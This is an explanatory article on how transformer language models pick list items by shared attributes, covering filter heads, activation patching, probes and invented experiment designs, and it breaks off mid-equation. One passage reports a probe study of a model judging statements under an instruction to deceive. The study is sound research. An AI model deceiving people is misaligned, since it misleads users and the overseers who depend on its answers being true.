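# How language models match items by shared attributes: evidence from list-based tasks

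## What a list-matching task asks of a language model

A list-matching task gives a language model a few items and asks which of them fits a condition. Researchers use such tasks to study how a model retrieves facts about things, compares them and settles on one. A typical prompt runs:

> Options: Bus, Plum, Scooter, Phone. Which is the same kind of thing as a peach?

The peach is the target, the item whose attribute the answer must share. An attribute is a way in which things can be alike, such as kind or profession, and a value is a particular kind or profession, such as fruit or actor. The four listed items are the candidates, and the three wrong ones are distractors. If the question were "Find the fruit", the answer would still be plum, but the prompt would name the value. The condition a candidate must meet, in this case being a fruit, is the criterion (papers often call it the predicate).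 The peach prompt is a target-matching task, and "Find the fruit" is a stated-criterion task.

"Find the fruit" comes from *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, in which Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also asked models to pick out the actor among three celebrities or the landmark in Peru. Nearly all their prompts name the required value. The exception asks which word rhymes with "glue", so the model must work out the sound itself. Their results are direct evidence about the version that states the criterion, but applying them to the peach question requires inference.

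### Five logical steps

As a matter of logic, the peach question breaks into five steps:

1. Find the target's value: a peach is a fruit.
2. Find each candidate's value: a bus is a vehicle, a plum is a fruit, a scooter is a vehicle, a phone is a device.
3. Compare each candidate's value with the target's.
4. Choose the candidate whose value agrees.
5. State the answer in the form that the question asks for.

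The first step includes deciding which attribute counts. A peach is a fruit, but it is also a food and a roundish object. The plum matches it on all three, so the choice of attribute doesn't change the answer here. It would if a loaf of bread and a tennis ball replaced the plum. The instruction "Find the fruit" specifies the attribute, which removes the first step and leaves the other four. In the last step, a multiple-choice version requires a letter, so a model could settle on the right item and still give the wrong letter.

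Sen Sharma and colleagues divide the work into broader phases, named after operations in functional programming. "Map" determines what each item is, which corresponds to the second step above. "Filter" picks out the items that meet the criterion. "Reduce" turns those items into the requested answer, whether a name, a letter or a count.

Either division describes the problem, but a model can solve the problem without following it. Llama-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, answered 99.32 percent of the object questions correctly whether Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before or after the list. But their experiments on the model's internals suggest that it found the answers differently in the two cases.

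More direct evidence shows that a model can have the facts and choose on other grounds. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked them for the length of each river. Ranking the items by the models' own figures gave the right answer more often than asking the models directly. The order of the two names was the surface cue that influenced answers most. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favored. Fame and word association had smaller effects. For the smallest models, a simple regression on such cues predicted the choice better than the models' own figures did.

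The largest models in that study, at about 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures, and so did models of every size when they wrote out their reasoning. The tasks compared two magnitudes, and the models were small by current standards, so the result does not imply that a model would take a shortcut on the peach question. But it does show that a model can have a value available and not use it to choose. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar result for measurements. The difference between the numerals and the difference between the units predicted models' preferences better than the exact quantities did. Models had difficulty when those two cues conflicted, as in a comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, where the larger number has the smaller unit.

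### The parts of a transformer

Researchers have to look at a model's parts to find out which steps it actually takes. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers that predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For the candidate "Ukulele", Sen Sharma and colleagues count the token "Uk" as the start of the right answer.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-70B). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, a late layer can still use what an early layer contributed.

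Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. One is the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this process as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the associated content. In this way, an MLP layer could add "fruit" to the vector at "Plum" without any information from the rest of the prompt.

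Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position a head computes how much weight to give to every token available to it, by a formula that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

$$\text{weights} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *q* is the query, a vector that the head computes from the current token's residual stream. *K* is a stack of keys, one computed from the residual stream of each available token. Multiplying the query by a key gives a single score, which is high when the two vectors are large and point in similar directions. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores from growing too large when the vectors have many entries. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors,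 the values (unrelated to the values of an attribute), and adds the result, after a further matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys thus determine how much the head draws from each token's value vector, which contains the information to be moved.

As an invented example, suppose the peach prompt ends in "Answer:" and, at the colon, an attention head gives a scaled score of 3 to Plum and 0 to each of Bus, Scooter and Phone. If we ignore the other tokens, softmax gives Plum a weight of 0.87 and each of the others about 0.04. The head then moves mostly information from "Plum" to the colon.

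The colon is important because the model makes its prediction from the last position. It converts the final vector there into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Information about the candidates can affect the answer only if it reaches that position. Some attention heads seem to specialise in such transfers. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys dozens of proposed types, including heads that copy names and heads that pick out the correct letter in a multiple-choice question.

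### Why the order of question and list matters

A head at a given position has access only to that token and the ones before it. This restriction follows from predicting the next token. In the peach prompt, the question comes last, so the model processes "Plum" before it reaches "peach". The vector at "Plum" can therefore encode that a plum is a fruit, but not whether it matches the target. The model can begin comparing items with the target only at "peach" or later.

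When the target comes before the list, the model can compare each item with the target as it processes that item, and store the result in the item's vector. Whether it does so has to be tested. Researchers run the task in both orders because the architecture allows this strategy only when the target comes first.

### Interventions

Activation patching is the main tool for finding out what a component contributes. It replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on the source prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the destination prompt "The Colosseum is in", overwrites that layer's output with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more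 likely relative to "Rome". If it does, the layer's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The change cannot come from language or grammar, because the two prompts share both. Ablation is less specific, because it overwrites a state with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and performance drops if the state mattered for any reason. Both methods can miss components that matter. Patching detects only those that handle the difference between the two prompts, and ablation can make an important head look dispensable because backup heads partly make up for its loss.

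### Information that a model carries and information that it uses

Researchers could also look for the word "fruit" in the vector at "Plum" without intervening. They would usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. If the probe does well, the property is decodable, meaning that the classifier can extract it from the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that decodability shows only correlation, since a vector can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later component uses.

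*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a model can encode information its task doesn't require. The researchers trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one encoder with 82.8 percent accuracy, against 82.9 percent for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for that design fell to about 61 percent. These networks predate today's transformers, but the lesson also applies to lists. A model is likely to represent a scooter as a vehicle even when the task doesn't involve vehicles.

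In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) combined a probe for truthfulness with an intervention on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google transformer with about nine billion parameters. The model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. The researchers split its internal vectors into thousands of features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating these shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

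When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and "probe-only" features do have some effect. But the ordering held, and inspecting the probe alone would not have revealed it. For the peach prompt, then, finding "fruit" at "Plum" would show that the model has the information it needs for the comparison, but only an intervention could show that it makes the comparison.

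### Three accounts of what the model computes

On the first account, the model matches candidates when it has to answer. Attention heads acting near the end of the prompt, which Sen Sharma and colleagues call filter heads, carry the criterion in their queries and give most weight to the candidates whose keys fit it. On the second account, the model tests each candidate as it reads the list and stores the result, a match flag, in its internal state for that candidate. On the third, the model chooses by overall similarity. It picks plum because plum's representation is closest to that of peach, without separately testing whether both are fruits.

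More than one of these accounts can be true. Sen Sharma and colleagues found signs of both the first and the second in the same model, even within prompts that put the question first. Similarity can also work alongside knowledge of categories. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told models that a category has a made-up property, being "daxable", and asked whether something else has it too. Models were more likely to say yes when the thing belonged to the category, and also when it resembled the category. In the peach prompt, the question comes last, so the candidates cannot carry match flags for a target that the model has not yet processed. That leaves late matching and overall similarity, alone or in combination. If the question came first, all three accounts would be possible.

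## How the prompts are designed

The wording of a list question determines which of the five steps a model has to take, so a finding from one wording may not hold for another. These questions take four main forms.

### Four forms of question

This stated-criterion prompt comes from Sen Sharma and colleagues:

> Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit in the options presented above.

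It requires every step except the first, finding the target's value.

A target-matching prompt gives an example instead of the value:

> Options: Neymar, Hillary Clinton, Clint Eastwood. Who among these people has the same profession as Meryl Streep?

Sen Sharma and colleagues used this list but asked for the actor. With the invented question above, the model must first identify Streep as an actor. The words "same profession" specify which attribute to match, while the peach question leaves this partly to the model. An odd-one-out question leaves even more to the model, which must infer from the candidates what most of them share. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried some of these, but only to examine the heads' attention patterns.

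A same-or-different prompt has two items and no list:

> Are a peach and a plum the same kind of thing? Answer Yes or No.

The model must compare the two values but doesn't have to choose an item, so this format isolates the comparison better than a list does. However, a model can score 50 percent on a balanced set by always answering yes.

The last form asks about quantities, as in the river questions of Lehmann and colleagues:

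> Which is longer, the Danube or the Nile?

To pick the longer of two rivers, the model needs both lengths and must determine which is greater, whereas the other prompt forms test whether values match. Whether a river is "the longer one" depends on the river it is compared with, while a plum fits "Find the fruit" regardless of what else is in the list.

| Form | Value to look for | Comparison | Choice of an item |
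|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criterion | Given in the prompt | Each candidate with the named value | Yes |
| Target matching | Model must find it | Each candidate with the target's value | Yes |
| Same or different | None | Two values, for agreement | No |
| Quantities | None | Two values, for order | Yes, from two |

The form of the answer can also make a task harder. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) gave open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters pairs of sentences and asked which was more grammatical, sentence 1 or sentence 2. They ran every pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score exactly 50 percent. They also checked, without asking the question, which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Models generally scored better with this second method, and the difference tended to shrink as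 models grew. Models from two of the families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above chance when asked directly. A small model that fails the yes-or-no question about the peach and the plum might therefore have trouble answering that kind of question, rather than lack knowledge of the two fruits.

### Six tasks with the same first half

Sen Sharma and colleagues built six tasks. Each task states the criterion, and the tasks differ in what the model must do with the items that meet it. The table gives one example of each, with the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, the version of Llama-70B they tested. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,024 prompts in which the question follows the list.

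| Task | List | Asked for | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen | The fruit | Peach | 99.32% |
| Choose a lettered option | a. Banana, b. Paperclip, c. Oven, d. Dress, e. Church, f. Bench | The clothing | d | 98.63% |
| First match | Church, Scarf, Pendant, Slow cooker, Temple | The first building | Church | 78.42% |
| Last match | Horse, Anklet, Golf ball, Cow, Necklace | The last animal | Cow | 87.01% |
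| Count | Trombone, Flute, Guitar, Train, Car | The number of vehicles | Two | 67.38% |
| Check presence | Refrigerator, Museum, Notebook, Toaster, Juicer | Whether there is a kitchen appliance | Yes | 91.02% |

The letters lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and that of Llama-8B, which has about a ninth of the parameters, by only half a point, so the answer format had little effect in this case. Accuracy drops much more when the model must keep track of order or number as well as find a match. Changing the question from "which" to "which first" is unlikely to affect the model's ability to identify a church.

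The percentages are not directly comparable because the chance of guessing correctly differs between tasks. A guess would be right about half the time on a balanced set of presence questions and one time in six on the lettered list above, so 91 percent on presence is less impressive than it looks.

All four models that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested did better at finding the last match than the first. Llama-8B scored 68.65 percent on last match and only 50.88 percent on first match. The table's first-match and last-match examples each contain two matching items. If that is typical, a model that found both matches and chose between them at random would score 50 percent, close to Llama-8B's first-match result. The model may therefore be good at identifying matching items but have difficulty telling which came first. Checking this would require seeing whether its wrong answers were usually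 the other match.

### Combining a search with knowledge of kinds

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, a study published at the AAAI conference in 2025, made the search itself harder. A prompt in their benchmark might read:

> John has an apple. Mary has a dog. Tom has a lemon. So Mary has a kind of

The right continuation is "animal". The model must find the sentence about Mary and then identify the category that "dog" belongs to. If the last sentence begins "So the girl has", the model must also infer that Mary is the girl. Other versions negate the last sentence or turn it into a yes-or-no question. Combining these variations with different subjects (jobs, cities, landmarks, the uses of tools) gives 384 tasks.

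In Ni and colleagues' examples, "same" means that the identical item returns, as when "Mary" at the end matches "Mary" in the list, so these prompts don't quite test sameness in the sense of the peach question. Shared kinds matter indirectly. If the prompt above ended with "So the boys don't have a kind of", the answer would again be "animal", and noticing that John and Tom are both boys and that apples and lemons are both fruit would help. In the task closest to a same-or-different question, which uses synonyms, the model reads that Steven is selfless and must say whether he is altruistic.

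The April 2024 version of GPT-4 averaged 71.5 percent. Accuracy fell with each step that required more than recognizing a repeated item. On negated tasks with two such steps, even GPT-4 scored below 40 percent. The models did better on the component problems, such as completing "Papaya is a kind of", than on the combinations. All of these models are now more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the gap between components and combinations is a further sign, after the river questions, that a model can answer wrongly even when it knows the relevant facts.

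The errors support the same conclusion. Ni and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 100 from Vicuna-33B, an open model based on Llama. GPT-4 had named the kind of a wrong item in 79 of its answers and Vicuna in 88, such as "fruit" where the answer was "animal". Only 6 answers, all from Vicuna, were unrelated to any item in the prompt. The models could evidently match items to their kinds, but they did so for the wrong items. It is harder to tell which step went wrong. Ni and colleagues use the negated prompt about the boys as their example, and a model would also answer "fruit" there if it found the right people but overlooked the word "don't".

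The scoring also makes it risky to compare models. Five of the open models got credit whenever they gave the right answer a probability above one third (or one half for yes-or-no questions), even if they gave another answer a higher probability. The GPT models had to produce the right word.

### Why researchers drop the wrong answers

Mechanistic studies usually keep only trials that the model answers correctly. Sen Sharma and colleagues computed all their intervention scores on such trials, usually 512 at a time. Ni and colleagues selected tasks in a similar way, tracing the inner workings of Vicuna-33B on eight tasks that it could solve with high accuracy.

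Experiments that change a model's internal states are easier to interpret when the model already answers the prompts correctly. Suppose a researcher copies an internal state from a prompt about fruit into a prompt about vehicles, to see whether the model will now pick the fruit. If the model can't identify a plum as a fruit, the test will fail whatever the copied state contains. In an ablation experiment, if accuracy starts at 100 percent, every error that appears afterwards is due to the ablation.

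The selection removes a very different share of prompts from each task. For Llama-70B, it discards less than 1 percent of the choose-one prompts but almost a third of the counting prompts. A mechanism found in the remaining counting trials is therefore the one the model uses when it counts well, and the model may do something else when it counts badly.

The selection also keeps answers that were correct by luck. Suppose that every first-match list has two matches and that all of Llama-70B's errors come from choosing between them at random. It was wrong on 21.6 percent of the prompts, so it would have been right by luck on about another 21.6 percent. Those prompts would make up more than a quarter of the 78.4 percent that were kept. For the presence questions, the same reasoning gives about a tenth. These figures are rough because errors have other causes too, but they show that a model can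 answer correctly without having computed the answer correctly.

Some findings depend on trials that the model gets wrong. Ni and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest tasks in their benchmark and found that several groups of attention heads in Vicuna-33B gave less weight to the relevant words in the hardest tasks. When they forced these heads to attend to those words, accuracy rose to about the level of Llama-3-70B, a model twice the size.

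### Controls

The first requirement is a single valid answer. If a list contains both a plum and a cherry, "Find the fruit" has two right answers, and researchers can't learn anything about filtering from which one the model picks. First-match and counting tasks, however, need several matching items. Target-matching prompts are harder to design. If the question doesn't name the attribute, only one item should match the target on any attribute that a reader might reasonably have in mind.

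Patching experiments require more, because they involve two prompts. Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate one of theirs with this source prompt:

> Which one is a fruit in this list? Options: Cherry, Knife, Pen, Ambulance.

and this destination prompt:

> Which one is a vehicle in this list? Options: Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone.

Without intervention, the model should answer the second prompt with "Scooter". If the copied state carries the criterion "fruit", the answer should change to "Peach", which is called the transferred answer. If the state carries the finished answer, "Cherry" should become more likely. If it carries only the place of that answer in the list, the model should answer "Binder", which comes first in the second prompt's list, as "Cherry" does in the other list. The four words must differ so that these possibilities can be distinguished.

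Sen Sharma and colleagues also made sure that no two items in a list shared a first token, because they read the answer from the first token that the model predicts. "Tom", for example, could be the start of either Tom Hanks or Tom Cruise. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a single token may have kept them from studying other tasks of the same general type.

The position of the answer can affect the results even when the words in a prompt are well chosen. Some transfers failed because the model picked the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer. To reduce this effect, the researchers wrote several versions of each source prompt with the answer in different positions and averaged the copied states. The share of successful transfers rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

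Models can also treat positions in a list unequally for reasons unrelated to matching. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, gave models a short story in which someone reads a list of three nouns, takes a coffee break and reads the list again. They measured how much easier each noun was to predict the second time, and rotated the nouns through the positions so that no word had an advantage. For a model with 70 million parameters, a measure of how unpredictable each noun was fell by 62 percent for the first noun and 95 percent for the last. The last noun is easier to predict because the nouns before it show that the list is repeating. This explanation doesn't apply to a list that appears only once, but rotating the items is still useful there, because a researcher who always put the fruit last could mistake an effect of position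 for knowledge of fruit.

The attribute values should be unambiguous. Clint Eastwood is a safe answer to "Who is an actor?" in a list with a footballer and a politician. He would be a poor distractor in a list where the answer is a film director, because he also directs. When a question lets the model answer in its own words, acceptable answers can also be marked wrong. Of the 100 GPT-4 errors that Ni and colleagues examined, 21 were acceptable synonyms, such as "pet" for "animal". A list mostly avoids this problem, since the answer has to be one of the items.

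Finally, the model should know the facts. Llama-70B chose correctly on 98.44 percent of the profession questions, 99.22 percent of the nationality questions and all of the landmark questions. Gemma-27B, a Google model, scored only 91.60 percent on nationality. These scores suggest that the models know the facts about the right answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models know the facts about the distractors. A model could recognize Clint Eastwood as the actor without knowing who Neymar is. It is safer to ask for every value separately, as Lehmann and colleagues did with the lengths of rivers.

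### An illustration: one list and two questions

A prompt can pass all of these checks and still reward the wrong strategy. If the only fruit in the list is also the item that most resembles a peach in other ways, a model can get the answer right without considering kinds at all. One remedy is to keep the target and the list fixed and change only the attribute in the question. The following design is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment:

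> Options: Margot Fonteyn, Neil Armstrong, Shane Warne, Bob Marley. Who among these people has the same profession as Joan Sutherland?

Sutherland was an Australian opera singer, so the answer is Bob Marley. If "nationality" replaces "profession", the answer becomes Shane Warne.

| Candidate | Profession | Nationality | Relation to Sutherland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Marley | Singer | Jamaican | Same profession only |
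| Shane Warne | Cricketer | Australian | Same nationality only |
| Margot Fonteyn | Ballet dancer | British | Similar overall, but neither attribute matches |
| Neil Armstrong | Astronaut | American | Little in common |

Fonteyn is the important distractor. Like Sutherland, she was a star of the Covent Garden stage in the 1950s and 1960s, and both women became Dames. A model that goes by general resemblance should choose her for both questions, and be wrong twice. The expected scores are as follows:

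| Strategy | Profession question | Nationality question | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Choose the most similar person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Match profession, whatever the question | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Match the attribute in the question | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figure of 6.25 percent is one quarter times one quarter, on the assumption that the two guesses are independent.

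If Fonteyn were replaced by someone who had little in common with Sutherland, the most similar candidate would be either Marley or Warne. A model that relied on similarity would give the same name both times and be right once, averaging 50 percent. That is twice the score for guessing, and it would look like a partial ability to match attributes. With Fonteyn in the list, the same model would pick her both times and score zero.

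Real models will probably mix these strategies, so their choice of wrong answers matters as much as their score. Suppose a model gets 70 percent right over many lists of this type. It might match attributes on 70 percent of the trials and go by similarity on the rest, in which case all its errors would fall on people like Fonteyn. It might also match attributes on 60 percent and guess on the other 40, getting a quarter of those guesses right. Its errors would then be spread evenly over the three wrong candidates, at 10 percent of trials each.

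A proper experiment would need many such lists, with each candidate appearing equally often in each position. A model that always chose the second name would then score 25 percent, the same as guessing. The experiment would also need ten questions for each list, to check that the model knows the profession and nationality of all five people.

The weakest assumption is that the model being tested represents Fonteyn as the candidate most similar to Sutherland. It might instead represent Sutherland as closer to Marley, since both are singers. In that case, a model that picks the most similar candidate would score 100 percent on profession and 0 percent on nationality, the same as a model that always matches profession. The experimenter could check for this beforehand by asking the model which of the four is most like Sutherland, without mentioning an attribute, or by measuring the distances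 between its vectors for the five names.

Even a perfect score on both questions would not show how the model finds the match. It might retrieve "singer" for both Sutherland and Marley and find that their professions agree. Or the word "profession" might make it give more weight to everything connected with work, so that Marley becomes the person most similar to Sutherland for that question and Warne for the other. Both procedures produce the same answers on every list of this kind, so only an experiment on the model's internal states could show which one it uses.

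## How interventions separate retrieval, comparison and choice

Activation patching can show what an internal state carries if the source and destination prompts differ in a known way.

### An illustration: four changes to one prompt

The Sutherland question can serve as the destination prompt in another invented design:

> Options: Margot Fonteyn, Neil Armstrong, Shane Warne, Bob Marley. Who among these people has the same profession as Joan Sutherland?

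As before, the answer is Marley. Each of four source prompts changes one thing:

- **New target, same value.** Ella Fitzgerald, an American singer, replaces Sutherland. The answer is still Marley.
- **New target, another value.** Don Bradman, an Australian cricketer, replaces Sutherland. The answer is Warne.
- **New list.** The options are Pelé, Édith Piaf, Marie Curie and Alfred Hitchcock. The answer is Piaf.
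- **New attribute.** "Nationality" replaces "profession". The answer is Warne.

The experimenter copies a state from one of these prompts into the original. The state might carry the target's identity, the target's profession, the criterion a candidate must meet, or the finished answer. The table gives the expected answer in each case.

| Change in the source prompt | Identity | Profession | Criterion | Finished answer |
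|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target, same value | Marley | Marley | Marley | Marley |
| New target, another value | Warne | Warne | Warne | Warne |
| New list | Marley | Marley | Marley | Piaf |
| New attribute | Marley | Marley | Warne | Warne |

The Fitzgerald prompt is a control, so if copying a state from it changes the answer, the patch has disturbed something else. If a patch from the Bradman prompt changes the answer to Warne, the state carries at least one of the four things, but this result doesn't show which. With the new list, an answer of "Piaf" shows that the state carries a finished answer, because the name could only have come from the source prompt. Changing the attribute separates the criterion from facts about the target, because Sutherland is the same person with the same profession in both prompts, but the correct answer is a singer in one and an Australian in the other.

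None of these changes alone separates identity from profession, but combining two of them does. The experimenter can copy a state from the Fitzgerald prompt, which asks about profession, into a prompt that asks who shares Sutherland's nationality. If the state carries Fitzgerald's identity, the model should retrieve her nationality and answer "Armstrong". If it carries only her profession, the answer should remain "Warne". If it carries a criterion or a finished answer, the model should answer "Marley".

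The profession column depends on the assumption that the state holds the target's profession whichever attribute the question names. If the state held only the value the question asks for, it would switch to "Australian" in the nationality prompt and look the same as a criterion in this table. A question about who has a *different* nationality from Sutherland would distinguish the two, because it reverses the criterion but leaves her nationality unchanged.

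Repeating a patch at successive layers can show the order of the steps. If the results of patching the last token match the criterion column in the middle layers and the finished-answer column in the late layers, the model makes its choice between those layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this progression in Llama-70B with prompts that stated the criterion, where patches after about layer 60 of 80 carried over the source prompt's answer.

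### Query patching step by step

Their main experiment changes the criterion and the list together, and it copies only the queries of attention heads. Take the earlier pair of prompts, which ask for the fruit in a list with Cherry and for the vehicle in a list of Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter and Phone, but with each question after its list. For a single head, the procedure has three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes the source prompt, and the experimenter saves the head's query at the last token.
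2. In the destination run, the model processes the destination prompt without interference. It should answer "Scooter".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the destination prompt again, but with the saved query in place of the head's own.

The key and value vectors in the patched run still come from Binder, Peach and the other items in the destination list, so the patch changes only how the head distributes its attention weight over them. If the saved query carries the criterion "fruit", the head should shift its weight from Scooter to Peach, the transferred answer. Because the two lists have no items in common, a switch to "Peach" cannot be a copy of the source prompt's answer.

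The causality score is the share of trials in which the transferred answer comes out on top:

$$\text{causality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{c \in C_i} P_i(c) = t_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials, $C_i$ is the destination list in trial $i$, $P_i(c)$ is the probability that the patched model gives to candidate $c$, and $t_i$ is the transferred answer. The bracket is 1 when the most probable candidate is $t_i$ and 0 otherwise. An unpatched model would score 0, because the researchers keep only trials that it answers correctly, and the correct answer is never the transferred one. A patch that made the model pick at random from five candidates would score about 0.2. The score ignores words outside the list, so a trial can count as a success even if the model gives one of them a higher probability. It also misses cases where a patch makes the transferred answer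 more probable but not the top candidate. For that reason, the researchers sometimes also report the change in the transferred answer's logit.

### From one head to a set of heads

Patching one head seldom changes the answer. The other heads still carry the destination prompt's criterion, and some may compensate for the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched each head separately in Llama-70B and measured the effect on the logit of the transferred answer. The strongest head raised the logit by 3.5 and the next by 1.4, but most had little effect. Patching 79 heads together raised the logit by 9.

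The difficulty lies in finding the right set. Llama-70B has 5,120 heads, far too many to try every combination. The researchers instead learned a mask, a list of numbers with one entry $m$ for each head, which determines whether the head receives the source query:

$$q \leftarrow m\,q_{\text{source}} + (1-m)\,q_{\text{destination}}$$

With $m = 1$ the head gets the source query, and with $m = 0$ it keeps its own. An optimiser adjusts all the entries together to minimise a loss:

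$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}(t) + \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \in C,\; c \neq t} \text{logit}(c) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards a higher logit for the transferred answer $t$, and the second penalises high logits for the other candidates. The third is the sum of the mask's entries multiplied by the sparsity weight λ, so a head stays in the set only if it improves the first two terms by more than the penalty it adds.

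The researchers set λ to 0.02. At that value, a head is worth including if it widens the gap between the transferred answer and the average of the other candidates by more than 0.02. Lower values added irrelevant heads to the set, and higher values removed important ones. They tuned λ on Llama-70B and used the same value for the other models. They located the heads using 1,024 examples for each task and evaluated them on 512.

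A set chosen in this way can include heads that do little by themselves. Three of the 40 filter heads with individually reported effects slightly lowered the transferred answer's logit when patched alone. The learned set still had a higher causality score than sets of the same size chosen by individual effect or by attention pattern. The attention measure was the weight a head gave to the correct item minus the weight it gave to the most-attended wrong item.

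Choosing heads by attention can also leave out whole steps of a task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares the heads that matter causally in a vision-language model with an earlier ranking based on where heads attend while the model describes comic strips. The top 100 heads in that ranking include 23 of the 32 that read from the image, but none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. They also include only 3 of 18 heads involved in binding (linking pieces of information that belong together), the number expected by chance.

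### Keeping stray information out of the patch

A copied query may contain information besides the selection criterion. Filter heads occupy several layers, and a later head computes its query from a residual stream that already includes the output of earlier heads. If an earlier head has found the source answer, the later head's query may also reflect that answer's position in the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest this is probably why some patched models chose the item in the same position as the source answer.

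Averaging the queries over different positions of the cherry helps because the positional information partly cancels out while the criterion stays the same. But the cherry is always the answer, so the average could also encode "cherry", and such a query would probably match a peach better than a scooter. To rule this out, the researchers also used source lists that contained no fruit, and most transfers still succeeded.

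Another leak comes from the last two tokens of the prompt, "Answer" and a colon. The model processes "Answer" without access to the colon that follows, so it may begin to select an item there. The computation at the colon can then use that result, which still reflects the destination prompt's criterion. The researchers therefore patch the queries at both tokens when they evaluate a set of heads, although they locate the heads by patching only the colon. Patching both tokens made less difference than they expected. On objects, the causality score was 0.819 with one token patched and 0.863 with two, and on professions, one token did about as well as two.

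### Interventions on keys, items and whole heads

Query patching tests what the end of the prompt contributes to the match. To test what the candidates contribute, Sen Sharma and colleagues patch the query and also swap the keys of two items. In the example, the query for "fruit" would normally direct the heads to Peach. If Peach and Watch exchange keys but keep their value vectors, the heads should attend mostly to the position of Watch and retrieve its information. The model should then answer "Watch", although a watch is neither a fruit nor a vehicle. It did so in 78 percent of trials, which suggests that the keys carry each item's category. The test used only single-token items.

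To remove an item's match flag, the researchers replace the item's states at every layer with states from a neutral text, one that contains the word "Peach" but no question about fruit. The new states can encode that a peach is a fruit, but not that the prompt asks for one. The replacement might also do unrelated damage, which can be checked by making the same replacement in prompts that put the question last, where no match flag can exist. The damage was far smaller in those prompts.

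The researchers also add a match flag to a wrong item. They copy that item's states from a third prompt, which has the same list but a question to which the item is the right answer. For every other item, they use states from prompts in which that item is a wrong answer. If the model relies on match flags, it should choose the flagged item, even though that item fits neither the source question nor the destination question.

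Ablation tests whether the model needs the heads. In each ablated head, the researchers forced the last token to give all its attention to the start token, a marker placed before every prompt. Nothing comes before the start token, so its state is the same whatever the list contains. The head can therefore no longer bring information about the candidates to the last position. Ablating the filter heads severely reduced the model's ability to choose an item, while ablating the same number of random heads hardly affected it.

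Such a result does not show which step the heads perform. Both a head that compares candidates with the criterion and one that only fetches an item other heads have already selected would be indispensable. To find out what the filter heads pass on, the researchers also patched the heads' outputs between prompts that listed the same items in different orders. The copied outputs favoured both the answer from the source prompt and the item in the same position in the target prompt, so the heads may pass on the item, its position, or both.

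### Patching part of a vector

A single query may combine several kinds of information, so subspace methods copy only some of the directions in a vector and leave the rest unchanged.

One approach starts from the matrix that a head uses to compare the last token with a candidate. If we ignore the model's encoding of position, the head's score for a candidate, before scaling and softmax, depends on the product of its query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, turns the score into a sum:

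$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(h_q \cdot u_i)(h_k \cdot v_i)$$

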